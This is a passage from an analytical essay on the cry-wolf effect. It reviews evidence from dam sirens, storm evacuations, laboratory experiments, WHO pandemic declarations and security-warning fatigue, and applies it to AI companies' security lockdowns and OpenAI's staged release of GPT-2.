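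Much of that distrust was reasonable. Suppose the dam has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing each year (an invented figure), and false alarms come twice a year, as they did on average. Then only about one siren in 20,000 would be real, compared with about one tornado warning in four. The false alarms came from faults unrelated to the state of the dam, so a resident who hears the siren learns very little. By contrast, a forecaster who warns of a hurricane that then turns north has still shown that she can detect hurricanes.

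Living Snoqualmie's *Seattle Responds to Carnation's Concerns over Tolt Dam Warning System* reports that the sirens were shut off on 27 March 2024, the day of the eighth false alarm, and were still off while Seattle considered an outside review. False alarms can thus weaken protection even if the public keeps listening, because the people in charge of the warning system may switch it off.

### Wellington's missing flood

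On 8 June 2026 Wellington's mayor, Andrew Little, declared a local state of emergency for part of New Zealand's capital because forecasters expected a very large swell the next day. He told 1News that the swell could reach 8 or 9 metres, compared with about 5.5 metres in a damaging storm in 2020, and that about 350 houses were at risk or potentially at risk (*'Danger has reduced'*, 2026). Dawn's *Hundreds evacuated as waves batter New Zealand capital* (2026) reported that police set up cordons and hundreds of people left their homes.

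The waves came, some more than 11 metres high, but less often than forecast, and they did no major damage. The mayor lifted the emergency that evening. The radio show Wellington Mornings with Nick Mills broadcast a complaint that the city had been through another state of emergency for conditions that "simply did not eventuate". Little replied that he had acted on the forecast available at the time. He also recalled that in 2020 people had to leave in the middle of a storm and afterwards asked officials to be more proactive.

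The same coast had been evacuated in June 2021, when Andy Foster, then the mayor, declared an emergency and residents of about 120 homes in Breaker Bay left as a precaution. The storm did little damage, and a resident who had stayed called the response an overreaction in 1News' *Wellington storm response criticised as an 'overreaction' by resident* (2021). Five years later, a new mayor still ordered an evacuation, and hundreds of residents obeyed. This counts against a strong cry-wolf effect, although some people may have stayed who would otherwise have left.

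Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, argue that "institutional trust fatigue" is a greater danger than people tiring of warnings. The term describes what happens when people cite a precaution in political arguments as evidence that government is incompetent or overbearing. Their example is Cyclone Vaianu, which threatened the Hawke's Bay region in April 2026. Several councils there declared emergencies, but the mayor of Wairoa, Craig Little, refused to join them and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations.

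The example is less clear than they suggest. Craig Little also told Newstalk ZB that declaring an emergency needlessly "takes away the importance" of the next, which is the cry-wolf argument, but he made a technical judgement too, that local conditions did not meet the criteria. Melo (2026) reported in *'I made the choice to stay'* that many residents of the 550 coastal homes under evacuation orders also stayed, but this doesn't show that they distrusted the government; one of them, for example, was watching the sea for herself.

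Eaves and colleagues offer no measurements of trust before and after these events, so their claim is a plausible hypothesis. Researchers could test it by looking at who stops responding. If people are tired of warnings, those who have evacuated needlessly should become less willing to leave, whatever their politics. If the problem is political, willingness should fall most among opponents of the officials in charge, including people who have never had to evacuate. Phone data sorted by likely vote, as in the Irma study, could distinguish the two explanations if researchers also knew which homes had received earlier orders.

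The distinction matters for AI security because better forecasts can do little to resolve a political dispute. A legislator who has decided that warnings about AI are a pretext for regulation will not be persuaded by a drop in a developer's false alarm ratio from 75% to 60%.

### Do public reviews preserve trust?

Eaves and colleagues propose a public review after each event, in which officials explain what they knew and why they acted. They point to California, which requires open reports after emergencies, but concede that such reports often focus on what the agency learned and that accountability alone will not rebuild trust. They also want Māori tribes and community groups to help set the thresholds for action beforehand. Brenda Mackie's briefing *False Alarms and Near Misses* also recommends explaining false alarms afterwards. Neither piece cites a study comparing trust with and without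 a review.

In Carnation, an early apology and explanation did not preserve trust in the dam's warning siren. Living Snoqualmie reported that within a week of the first false alarm, the utility that runs the dam had apologised and agreed to answer questions at a public council meeting. But the alarms continued. In an independent review published by the City of Seattle (2025), the panel acknowledged that the false alarms had reduced trust in the warning system and might have reduced trust in the dam itself. The City of Carnation's *Comments on Third-Party Assessment of the Tolt Dam Early Warning System* (2025) raised "serious concerns" in response, including that the panel had not properly considered the town's lack of a mobile phone mast, which makes phone alerts unreliable.

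This doesn't show that reviews are useless. An explanation can help people accept an alarm that was reasonable when officials raised it, but the Carnation alarms were malfunctions, and residents wanted a siren that worked. A review that uncovers real incompetence should lower trust. In South Carolina, most people already supported the Floyd evacuation within about two months, so a review there was needed less to restore trust than to fix the traffic plan.

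A direct test would be fairly cheap. After the next evacuation that proves needless, officials could send a short account of the forecast and the decision to a random half of the households ordered to leave. They could then compare how many households in each half leave when the next order comes.

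## What do controlled experiments show?

Experimenters can randomly assign some people to receive more false alarms than others, which nobody can do with real tornadoes or hurricanes. In most experiments, people who receive more false alarms respond a little less to later warnings. Stating the probability of harm often improves people's decisions, though it can also make an unlikely disaster sound safe to ignore.

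### Cancelled electric shocks

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, began this research. In the experiments behind his book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984), he threatened people with a painful electric shock and then called it off. He later made a similar threat and measured how afraid they were. According to Nautilus, he found that every false alarm made warnings less credible. Breznitz chose strong threats because he expected them to make personality differences matter less and the general pattern easier to see.

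Participants may become less afraid without believing the warning less, since people also get used to waiting for a shock in a laboratory. The experimenter also decides whether the shock comes, so participants learn something about his intentions when he cancels it, as the villagers did with the shepherd boy. Breznitz's experiments therefore probably overstate how much credibility an honest forecaster would lose.

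### Sixty nights of road salting

LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015) tested whether false alarms change what people do. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details. The results cover 354 psychology students, who each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 imaginary nights.

Each night, students saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they lost $5,000. Salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%, since 20% of $5,000 is $1,000. Students could win a few real dollars if they managed their budget well.

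All the students except a control group also received advice from a computer program. LeClerc and Joslyn varied the number of false alarms by changing how likely freezing had to be before the program recommended salt. Some of the students who got advice also saw the probability of freezing and others didn't, and the table combines both groups.

| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance | Cost per night |
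|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,020 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students agreed with the advice no more often than the control group, who never saw it. The last column is based on the expected cost of each decision, so not salting the roads at a 30% chance of freezing counts as $1,500 whether or not they froze.

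The press picked up the comparison between the first two rows. With the program set to 10% instead of the sensible 20%, students trusted it less (by about 0.3 standard deviations), followed it less and made worse decisions (both by about 0.5). Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes the two psychologists calling false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings.

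Even that may be too strong, because the program in the first row also gave worse advice. It recommended salt 11 more times than the program in the second row, always when the chance of freezing was below 20%, and students were right to ignore those extra recommendations. Students who followed them lost money, so the quality of their decisions would fall even if they trusted the program as much as before.

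The results for students who could see the probabilities help to separate these explanations. Their compliance fell from 1.20 to 1.06, while compliance among students who got only advice fell from 1.11 to 1.05. A student who reads "12% chance of freezing" next to a recommendation to salt can tell that the advice is poor before any false alarm has happened. With about 40 people in each group, the fall among students who saw only the advice could be due to chance.

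Reducing false alarms below the normal level did little good. Among students who saw only the program's advice, raising its threshold from a 20% chance to 30% did not significantly improve trust, compliance or performance. But this is weak evidence that false alarms don't matter, because the false alarm ratio fell only from 64% to 60%.

Students gave the 40% program the highest trust ratings of the four, but they acted as if they had never seen its advice. It had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and many students presumably salted when its advice was not to. A survey that asked only about trust would not have shown that they were disregarding the advice.

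In an earlier version of the task, about 60% of the salting recommendations were false, and students stopped following the advice after an average of only three nights. That is too little time to learn the false alarm ratio. Perhaps one or two false alarms put them off, or perhaps they just didn't like paying $1,000 so often.

### When the forecaster exaggerates

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran a larger online experiment with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. They also measured how much protection people wanted, so they could detect a partial loss of response that wouldn't show up in a yes-or-no choice.

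Participants went through ten imaginary seasons. In each, they had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if extreme weather came and they had no protection. They saw a forecast giving the chance of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and then named the most they would pay for protection. One season, chosen at random at the end, determined their winnings, and the computer set a random price for protection in that season. Anyone who had offered at least that price bought protection and paid the random price rather than their own offer, so it made sense to name their true limit.

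One group got accurate probabilities, and 25% of its warnings in the first nine seasons proved false. A second group got forecasts that often overstated the danger, so 58% of its warnings proved false over the same period. A third group got forecasts that often understated the danger. In the tenth season, everyone got an accurate forecast without knowing it.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
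|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many misses | 349 | 202 |

False alarms reduced the average offer after a warning by 25 points, or about 8%. This is a real cry-wolf effect, because people were assigned to groups almost at random, but it is small, at 0.2 standard deviations. The forecast's stated probability had a much larger effect, and even people who had experienced many false alarms offered more when that probability was higher.

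Participants in the false-alarm group arguably reacted too little to a forecaster who really did exaggerate. The true chance of extreme weather after a warning averaged 43.5% in their group, compared with 72.5% in the accurate group. Someone who knew these odds and cared only about their average winnings would have offered 145 points less. Participants couldn't have fully learned the odds from nine seasons, but they reduced their offers by only about a sixth of that amount.

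Misses had the opposite effect. People who had seen many of them offered more for protection, even when the forecast was reassuring. Like the false-alarm group, they said they trusted the forecasts less. Losing trust in a forecaster can therefore make people more or less careful, depending on which kind of mistake the forecaster made.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also report that false alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offers about as much as false alarms in the last three. They conclude that lost trust in a warning does not return. But they had not planned this analysis, and the experiment took about ten minutes, so it can't show whether an executive will still resent a needless lockdown two years later.

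### Does it help to state the odds?

In the road-salting task, adding a probability helped more than changing the number of false alarms. With the program set to 20%, the decisions of students who saw only its advice cost an average of $1,050 a night, compared with $991 for those who also saw the chance of freezing. Following the advice exactly would have cost $920, so adding the probability removed nearly half of the avoidable cost. Compliance rose from 1.11 to 1.20 and trust from 2.42 to 2.83, though the increase in trust could be due to chance.

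Showing students the probability improved their decisions at every level of false alarms. This is useful, but it is a different benefit from protecting credibility, because the probability did not make students more tolerant of false alarms. Moving from the 20% program to the 10% program worsened their decisions by about as much whether or not they could see the probability.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) provides better evidence that probabilities protect credibility. In the experiment, 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which a player either pays a fixed cost or risks losing 100 tokens. For half the students the cost was 75 tokens, so paying made sense only when the chance of loss was above 75%. This version is closest to an AI security lockdown, because the precaution is expensive and most people would skip it without a warning.

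When paying was the right choice, students paid 88% of the time if they had only the probability, 82% if they had both the probability and a recommendation, 62% if they had only a recommendation, and 22% if they had neither. Recommendations did slightly better than probabilities in the rounds where students should have taken the risk, with 86% of choices correct compared with 81%.

Bolton and Katok attribute the weakness of recommendations partly to the cry-wolf effect. They estimate that each earlier error reduced a student's odds of following a forecast that called for the unusual choice by about 9% if the student saw only recommendations, and by about 5% if the student saw probabilities. In their view, a flat recommendation sounds certain, so an error discredits it more.

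But they counted every wrong forecast as a false alarm, even when the forecast favoured taking the risk and the loss then occurred. If the chance of loss varied evenly between 0% and 100%, as their averages suggest, about nine in ten errors in the expensive version were misses of this kind. Their result is good evidence that people gradually rely less on a source that is often wrong, but much weaker evidence about how they respond to needless precautions.

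Explaining the advice helped less than giving the number. In a second study, Bolton and Katok told some students exactly how the recommendation was made by comparing the cost with the expected loss, but those students were not significantly more likely to pay when they should have. *False Alarms and Near Misses* does recommend openness as a way to limit scepticism, but it concerns a different kind of explanation. The students learned the general rule beforehand, not why a particular warning had been false. LeClerc cites research on driver warning systems in which people tolerated false alarms better if they could recognise the cause.

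Giving people a probability can also backfire when the danger is unlikely but serious. LeClerc describes earlier road-salting experiments in which the penalty was $6,000, which made salting worthwhile from about a 17% chance of freezing. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less than students who saw only a temperature, because a one-in-five chance sounded too low to bother with. The same could happen if a security team told executives there was a 5% chance that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The team would need to state the size of the harm and the cost of the precaution along with the probability.

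In *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, a master's thesis at the University of Oklahoma, Fields (2025) randomly assigned 347 people to see either traditional tornado warnings or maps shaded by the probability that a tornado will hit each place, in three simulated exposures. People found the shaded maps more novel and dramatic, and no harder to understand. But the traditional warnings led people to think a tornado was more likely and more severe, and made them more inclined to protect themselves.

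Fields interprets this to mean that the shaded maps raise concern near the storm and lower it further away. If so, the lower average is partly an improvement, because the people who feel safer often are safer. Participants didn't report much fatigue from the warnings, and those who reported more fatigue trusted forecasters more. Fields concludes that the data do not support fears of warning too often, but three simulated warnings are probably too few to cause much fatigue.

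### Air traffic controllers

People who handle alarms for a living receive far more of them than the participants in these experiments. Air traffic controllers get an automatic alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records for 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones, and no more of their aircraft came too close together. Controllers had often begun to separate the aircraft before the alert sounded.

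This study was observational, and with only five facilities to compare, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Other operators do seem to react to false alarms. LeClerc cites experiments in which people responded more slowly to alarms that were more often false, and Nautilus describes alarm fatigue among nurses in intensive care units.

Controllers may be different because they can see the aircraft. The alert backs up their own judgement, and they can dismiss a false one quickly. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of West African airspace, suggests that false alerts could do more harm where they sound the same as the system's other alarms, since controllers might start ignoring all of them.

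An AI company's security engineers are somewhat like the controllers, because they can read the test results and judge a warning on its merits. Its executives are more like the students who saw only a recommendation. Giving executives the evidence behind a warning might therefore help even if the number of false alarms stayed the same.

### From a hundred rounds to one lockdown

Taken literally, the experimental estimates imply that one needless lockdown would do little damage. The false-alarm group in the British experiment saw about three more false alarms than the accurate group and offered 8% less for protection. In Bolton and Katok's game, one additional error would lower compliance with a bare recommendation from 62% to about 60%.

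A real lockdown could easily matter more than that. A needless lockdown may be the security team's entire record, whereas one error in a hundred rounds is a small part of a forecaster's. The stakes are also higher, since the students lost only a few tokens and the money wasn't their own, while an executive who approved the lockdown may have lost months of research and had to defend the decision to a board. On the other hand, executives, unlike the students, have weeks to discuss a warning and can ask the security team what went wrong.

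Feedback is a more basic difference. In Bolton and Katok's game, a student who paid for protection still saw whether the loss would have happened. A company that locks up a model may not find out. If it doesn't, its executives can't learn from experience whether the warning was right, so their opinion of the security team will depend heavily on what they thought beforehand.

After several quiet years, executives could come to believe that nobody will steal a model, even if the security team never issued a warning. LeClerc cites research showing that people judge an unlikely event to be less probable when they learn about it through experience than when someone tells them the odds. An experiment on AI security would therefore need a comparison group that goes through the same quiet period without any false alarms.

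## Do officials and employees stop acting after needless precautions?

The households and students in the earlier studies decided only for themselves. Officials and employees take precautions as part of their jobs, and a needless one can bring them public criticism or weeks of lost work. Either can discourage them from acting again, even if they still believe the danger is real.

The best-documented case among officials is the World Health Organization (WHO). Critics accused it of exaggerating the 2009 flu pandemic, and in 2014 it was slow to declare an emergency over Ebola. An official review listed the earlier criticism among the causes of the delay, but published emails give more direct evidence that the WHO held back for fear of offending African governments. Employees also work around security measures, but usually because they take effort, whether or not there has been a false alarm.

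### Forty million vaccinations and no epidemic

In early 1976 a strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. Some scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, director of the US Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed vaccinating the whole population, and President Ford agreed in March. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the disease never reappeared. Public health authorities steadily lost credibility, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). The government suspended the programme in December after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk at about one death per two million vaccinations, which implies about 20 deaths.

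The chapter *Reflections* reports that almost everyone Sencer consulted thought a pandemic was less likely than not. But Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, refused to put a number on the probability, and Ford heard only that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown. The epidemiologist Reuel Stallones later explained the vaccine committee's reasoning with a two-by-two table much like the one forecasters use. The only outcome it counted as a failure was a pandemic without a vaccination programme. It treated a false alarm as harmless, although the false alarm damaged the CDC's reputation.

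A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists considered above suspicion. The two men predicted that for some years people would accuse it of crying wolf whenever it proposed something new in preventive medicine. They made this prediction only two years after the programme, and it was about whether others would believe the CDC, not whether the CDC's own officials would still dare to sound an alarm.

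The government kept vaccinating people against flu, but on a smaller scale. Less than two weeks after taking office in 1977, health secretary Joseph Califano had to decide whether to release flu vaccine that officials had withheld because of the side effect. He released it for people at high risk. By 1978 the government was proposing a programme against another strain, Russian flu, again limited to high-risk groups. Officials may have learned caution from 1976, but Neustadt and Fineberg offer other reasons for the smaller programme. Russian flu seemed mild, and nobody had settled who would pay if vaccinated people sued.

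They also thought Sencer could have prepared for a pandemic without risking so much credibility. His memo combined the decision to start making the vaccine, which was urgent, with the decision whether to inject everyone, which could wait. The government could have stockpiled the vaccine and announced that vaccination would begin after a second outbreak of a given size. State officials who had doubted the programme said they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of such an outbreak.

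### The charge that WHO exaggerated

In April 2009 WHO declared an international emergency over a new strain of H1N1 flu, and on 11 June it declared a pandemic. The virus spread around the world, but most cases were mild. The pandemic declaration was therefore a false alarm only if the feared event was a pandemic as deadly as many experts expected, rather than any pandemic.

A year later, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe passed a formal resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), accusing WHO of having "vastly overestimated" the danger. It also complained of wasted public money, unjustified fear and possible influence by drug companies. The resolution's supporters feared that people would lose confidence in public health advice, which could be disastrous in a worse pandemic.

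An outside committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had examined the 1976 programme with Neustadt, then reviewed WHO's conduct. In its report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (WHO, 2011), the committee argued that critics should judge WHO by what it knew at the time. The early figures were alarming. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August 2009 a US presidential advisory council described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. Later estimates of the real toll were about a fifth of the midpoint of that range, but children were still seven times as likely to die as in an ordinary flu season, and working-age adults twelve times as likely.

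The committee found no evidence that drug companies had influenced WHO. It also found that WHO had waited to declare a pandemic until the virus was undeniably spreading within communities in several regions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that WHO rushed the declaration to enrich vaccine makers.

Some of WHO's conduct had fed the suspicion, though. One of its web pages had said that pandemics cause enormous numbers of deaths, although the official definition depended only on how widely a disease spreads. WHO changed some of its pages without explanation, so people suspected it of quietly rewriting the definition to fit a mild virus. It also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until August 2010, when it disclosed that five members of the advisory committee and one outside adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. The secrecy gave people a reason to doubt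 WHO's honesty as well as its competence, which the mild pandemic had already called into question.

Governments did little to prepare for the next emergency. Fineberg's committee proposed a $100 million crisis fund and a reserve of emergency health workers, but neither existed when Ebola broke out. Complacency after a mild pandemic could explain this, and so could the 2008 financial crisis, which had left governments short of money. Nobody seems to have shown that states refused to act because they thought WHO had cried wolf.

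### The Ebola declaration of 2014

WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014 and declared an international emergency on 8 August. In *Emails*, an Associated Press investigation, Cheng and Satter (2015) used internal documents to reconstruct what happened in between.

As early as 25 March, a memo described dying health workers and reports of infections in Liberia and Sierra Leone. In mid-April an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office wrote to headquarters that the known cases were only a small part of the total and asked for experienced staff. Meanwhile, a WHO spokesman was saying publicly that the outbreak was no different from earlier ones.

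On 4 June a WHO scientist told Sylvie Briand, the head of its department for epidemic diseases, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an international emergency over Ebola. She replied the next day that this would not help to control the disease and might harm the countries involved. On 10 June she and others warned WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, that Ebola might soon reach three more countries, but said that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act". Chan declared an emergency after nearly 1,000 people had died.

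In the Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015), Ashish Jha of Harvard called the delay in sounding the alarm the "most egregious failure" in the world's response. Within five years, critics had condemned WHO both for warning too strongly and for warning too late.

### Did the criticism of 2009 cause the delay?

The best evidence that fear of another false alarm contributed to the delay comes from the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts whom WHO's governing board asked to assess the Ebola response. The panel interviewed senior WHO staff and then listed criticism of the H1N1 declaration as one cause, along with reluctance to challenge governments, worry about the economies of the affected countries, and poor data. It did not rank these causes or explain how it had established that the criticism mattered.

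Cheng and Satter quote no email that mentions H1N1. The absence is only weak evidence against the panel's finding, because they published only some of the emails, and few officials would write down that they were afraid of looking foolish again. The quoted emails show officials worrying about angering African governments, damaging their economies and interfering with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO later denied that political considerations played any role, according to BuzzFeed News' *WHO*, but the denial is hard to reconcile with a memo warning of a hostile act.

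WHO's other decisions help narrow down the causes of its delay over Ebola. It declared an international emergency over polio in May 2014, three months before the Ebola declaration, so the criticism of 2009 had not made it unwilling to declare emergencies in general. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) points out that Chan convened an emergency committee on MERS, a respiratory disease mostly found in the Arabian peninsula, nine times without declaring an emergency, but did not convene one on Ebola before August. Officials who were afraid only of a false alarm could have held a meeting and decided against a declaration, as they did with MERS. Fear of offending Guinea and its neighbours better explains why they did not hold a meeting on Ebola sooner.

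Budget cuts had weakened WHO. Its outbreak department shrank by about 20% in 2013, and at a meeting on 2 June 2014 one of its scientists warned that the agency was "overwhelmed with outbreaks". This helps explain why some of the managers it sent to Guinea had no idea how to handle an Ebola epidemic. It explains less about the declaration, because convening a committee costs very little and the June memo shows that several of the overworked officials had noticed how serious the outbreak was.

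Poor information better explains why WHO didn't declare an Ebola emergency in April than why it still hadn't in early June. Earlier outbreaks had been small, and the largest, in Uganda in 2000, had infected only 425 people. Guinea's health ministry reported only confirmed cases, and a WHO expert thought it did so partly to reassure foreigners working in the mines. But by early June the outbreak was larger than the Ugandan one, and WHO's own staff in Africa were asking for an emergency declaration.

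Abeysinghe, in *Action and Inaction*, argues that WHO was slow to declare Ebola an international emergency in 2014 because of how it applied its emergency rules. Officials usually looked for new diseases that could spread quickly between countries. H1N1 was a new strain that spread easily through the air, while Ebola had been known since 1976 and spreads only through close contact. WHO could therefore have acted quickly in 2009 and slowly in 2014 without having changed its attitude to false alarms. This probably explains some of the early delay, but the rules are broad enough that officials could have declared the emergency sooner. Abeysinghe also notes that WHO gave Ebola its highest internal emergency grade several weeks before the declaration. By then, at least, officials believed the danger was real but were still reluctant to declare an international emergency.

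That reluctance was partly reasonable. Briand said that an emergency declaration was like a death warrant for a developing country, because other countries cut off travel and trade. More than 40 countries did impose restrictions beyond WHO's advice. Officials would have had to weigh this harm even if nobody had criticised them over H1N1.

The criticism of 2009 probably contributed to the delay, since experts who interviewed the people involved concluded that it did. But the available documents don't show that WHO would have acted sooner without it. WHO's fear of angering governments is much better documented and explains more of what it did in June.

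### Employees have a limited budget for security

Employees rarely decide whether their company takes a precaution, but they can decide how carefully to follow it. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security rules. The researchers concluded that employees weigh a rule's burdens against its benefits to themselves and their employer. These burdens include lost time, things to remember, missed opportunities and embarrassment, such as having to refuse a colleague a favour.

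Each employee has a limited amount of effort to give to security, which the three researchers call the compliance budget. Every rule uses up some of it, and once it runs out, people look for workarounds, even to a rule they would have followed had it been the only one.

Suppose a researcher will put up with 30 minutes of security work a day, and her existing rules take 20. A new rule that takes another 15 puts her five minutes over her limit. She might save those five minutes by lending a colleague her access card, so that the new rule looks successful while an old one fails. (The numbers are invented, and few people keep such exact accounts.)

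In this model, a new rule uses up the same amount of the researcher's budget whether or not the danger behind it was real. But if she learns that the precaution was needless, she may see less benefit in the next one and be less willing to put effort into it.

Researchers can learn how employees reason from seventeen interviews at two firms, but not how many reason this way or what their limits are. The model is also hard to disprove, since a researcher can explain almost any violation by saying the budget had run out. To test it properly, researchers would need to add or remove security tasks for randomly chosen employees, then check whether those employees became more or less careful about unrelated rules.

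*Security Fatigue* (2016), by Brian Stanton and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found similar weariness among ordinary computer users. The study analysed interviews with 40 people, none of them computer security experts. The interviewers had asked about online activity and security in general, but more than half of the people described being tired of security. They felt overwhelmed by passwords and decisions, and some had stopped trying. Others said they had nothing worth stealing, or that security was the job of their bank or employer.

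The finding is more convincing because the participants raised the subject themselves. But the interviews can't show whether people make careless choices because they are tired of security, or say they are tired because that is a respectable excuse for carelessness.

### Why people click through warnings

Web browsers show a warning when they can't verify that a website is genuine. Such a warning can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but far more often the site's owner has made a mistake with its security certificate. For *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues surveyed more than 400 internet users and then tested five warnings in a laboratory on 100 people, 20 for each warning. Participants had to look up information on their bank's website and in a university library catalogue, and a warning appeared each time.

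| Warning | Ignored it at the bank | Ignored it at the library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| New single-page design | 45% | 80% |
| New multi-page design | 60% | 95% |

The experiment could not test for the cry-wolf effect that the paper's title suggests, because the researchers varied only the warning and every participant already had their own history of false alarms. Years of harmless warnings may well have taught people to click through them.

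The differences in the table show that people had not simply stopped believing warnings. With the new single-page design, which explained the risk more clearly, they were much more careful on their bank's site than on a library catalogue. This is sensible, since a thief can do little with a book search. If they had dismissed all certificate warnings as false, they would have ignored the warning about equally often on both sites.

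Getting past Firefox 3's warning, by contrast, took several steps, and some people gave up or could not work out how to do it. This protected them because leaving the site, the safe choice, had become easier than continuing. Security measures at work usually have the opposite effect, because following the rules takes more time and effort than breaking them.

Sunshine and colleagues concluded that better wording was not enough, because too many people ignored even the best warning. They recommended that browsers block dangerous connections outright and stop warning about harmless ones.

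Professional security analysts also spend much of their time on alerts that reveal no threat. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about security alarms. The practitioners confirmed that most alarms were false, but attributed many of these to "benign triggers", in which the software correctly detects unusual activity that turns out to be legitimate. An employee logging in from a hotel abroad could cause one. An analyst who finds such an explanation learns that the software works but needs adjusting for business travel, whereas a malfunction gives the analyst a reason to distrust it.

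*Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reviews the wider research. Analysts receive more alerts than they can investigate, and many are false, which makes it easier to overlook a real attack. But the term "alert fatigue" covers both having too many alerts and losing trust in them. An analyst with 500 accurate alerts and time for only 50 would miss attacks even while trusting the software. To tell the two problems apart, researchers would have to vary the number of alerts and the share that are false separately.

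### Disbelief, exhaustion and fear of blame

Someone who ignores a warning may think the danger is unlikely, be too tired to take another precaution, or fear criticism if nothing happens. All three can follow a needless lockdown, and they look the same to a security team whose request has been refused.

| | Disbelief | Exhaustion | Fear of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person still think the danger is real? | Less than before | Often | Often |
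| Would it have happened if the earlier precaution had proved necessary? | No | Yes | Probably not |
| What would probably help? | Better evidence about the danger | Less work, or easier rules | A decision rule agreed in advance |

Disbelief and fear of blame are cry-wolf effects, but exhaustion is not, because it can follow any long precaution, even a necessary one. The three can also occur together. Some of the tired computer users in the 2016 interviews said they had nothing worth stealing, and people who are sick of a precaution have a motive to decide that the danger is small.

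The Ebola delay fits fear of blame better than disbelief, at least by the summer. The staff who warned their director-general that the disease could reach three more countries took the danger seriously. They feared a hostile reaction from governments, which could have followed even a fully justified declaration, and probably also a repeat of the accusations of 2010.

A company could start to tell the three apart by privately asking those who refused how great they think the danger is, and comparing their answers with what they said before the last lockdown. A large drop in their estimates would suggest disbelief. If their estimates had not changed, the company could offer to do most of the extra work for them. People who were exhausted should then agree, while those afraid of blame would still hesitate until someone else took responsibility for the decision.

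Better evidence about the danger does little to help an official who already believes in it but fears the consequences of acting. The Ebola panel suggested an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO would not have to choose between saying nothing and declaring a full international emergency. The trigger that Neustadt and Fineberg proposed for swine flu could also help, because an official who follows a published rule is easier to defend than one who acts on a hunch. But their trigger was a second outbreak, and a company protecting model weights can't wait for a first theft, so it would have to act on an earlier sign, such as a model reaching a capability threshold.

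## What did the staged release of GPT-2 do to OpenAI's credibility?

In February 2019 OpenAI declined to publish the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model in steps, finishing that November, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics still cite the episode as a case of an AI company crying wolf.

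GPT-2 brought OpenAI ridicule, but much of it came within days of the announcement, before anyone could know whether the model would do harm. Nobody seems to have measured whether the episode made people less willing to support later precautions. Several other developers copied the staged release.

### From a refusal to a schedule

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write several coherent paragraphs on a familiar subject, though it usually needed a few attempts and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, listed possible misuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing. Because of these risks, OpenAI released a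 technical paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI called this decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss the implications, and promised to return to the subject in six months.

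OpenAI's February announcement gave no schedule for releasing the larger versions of GPT-2. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in a May update to the same page, when it published the next size up. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revised stance. By November OpenAI was writing of its "original staged release plan", but its critics in February had been reacting to its refusal to release the full model.

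| Date (2019) | Model released | Share of full size | What OpenAI said at the time |
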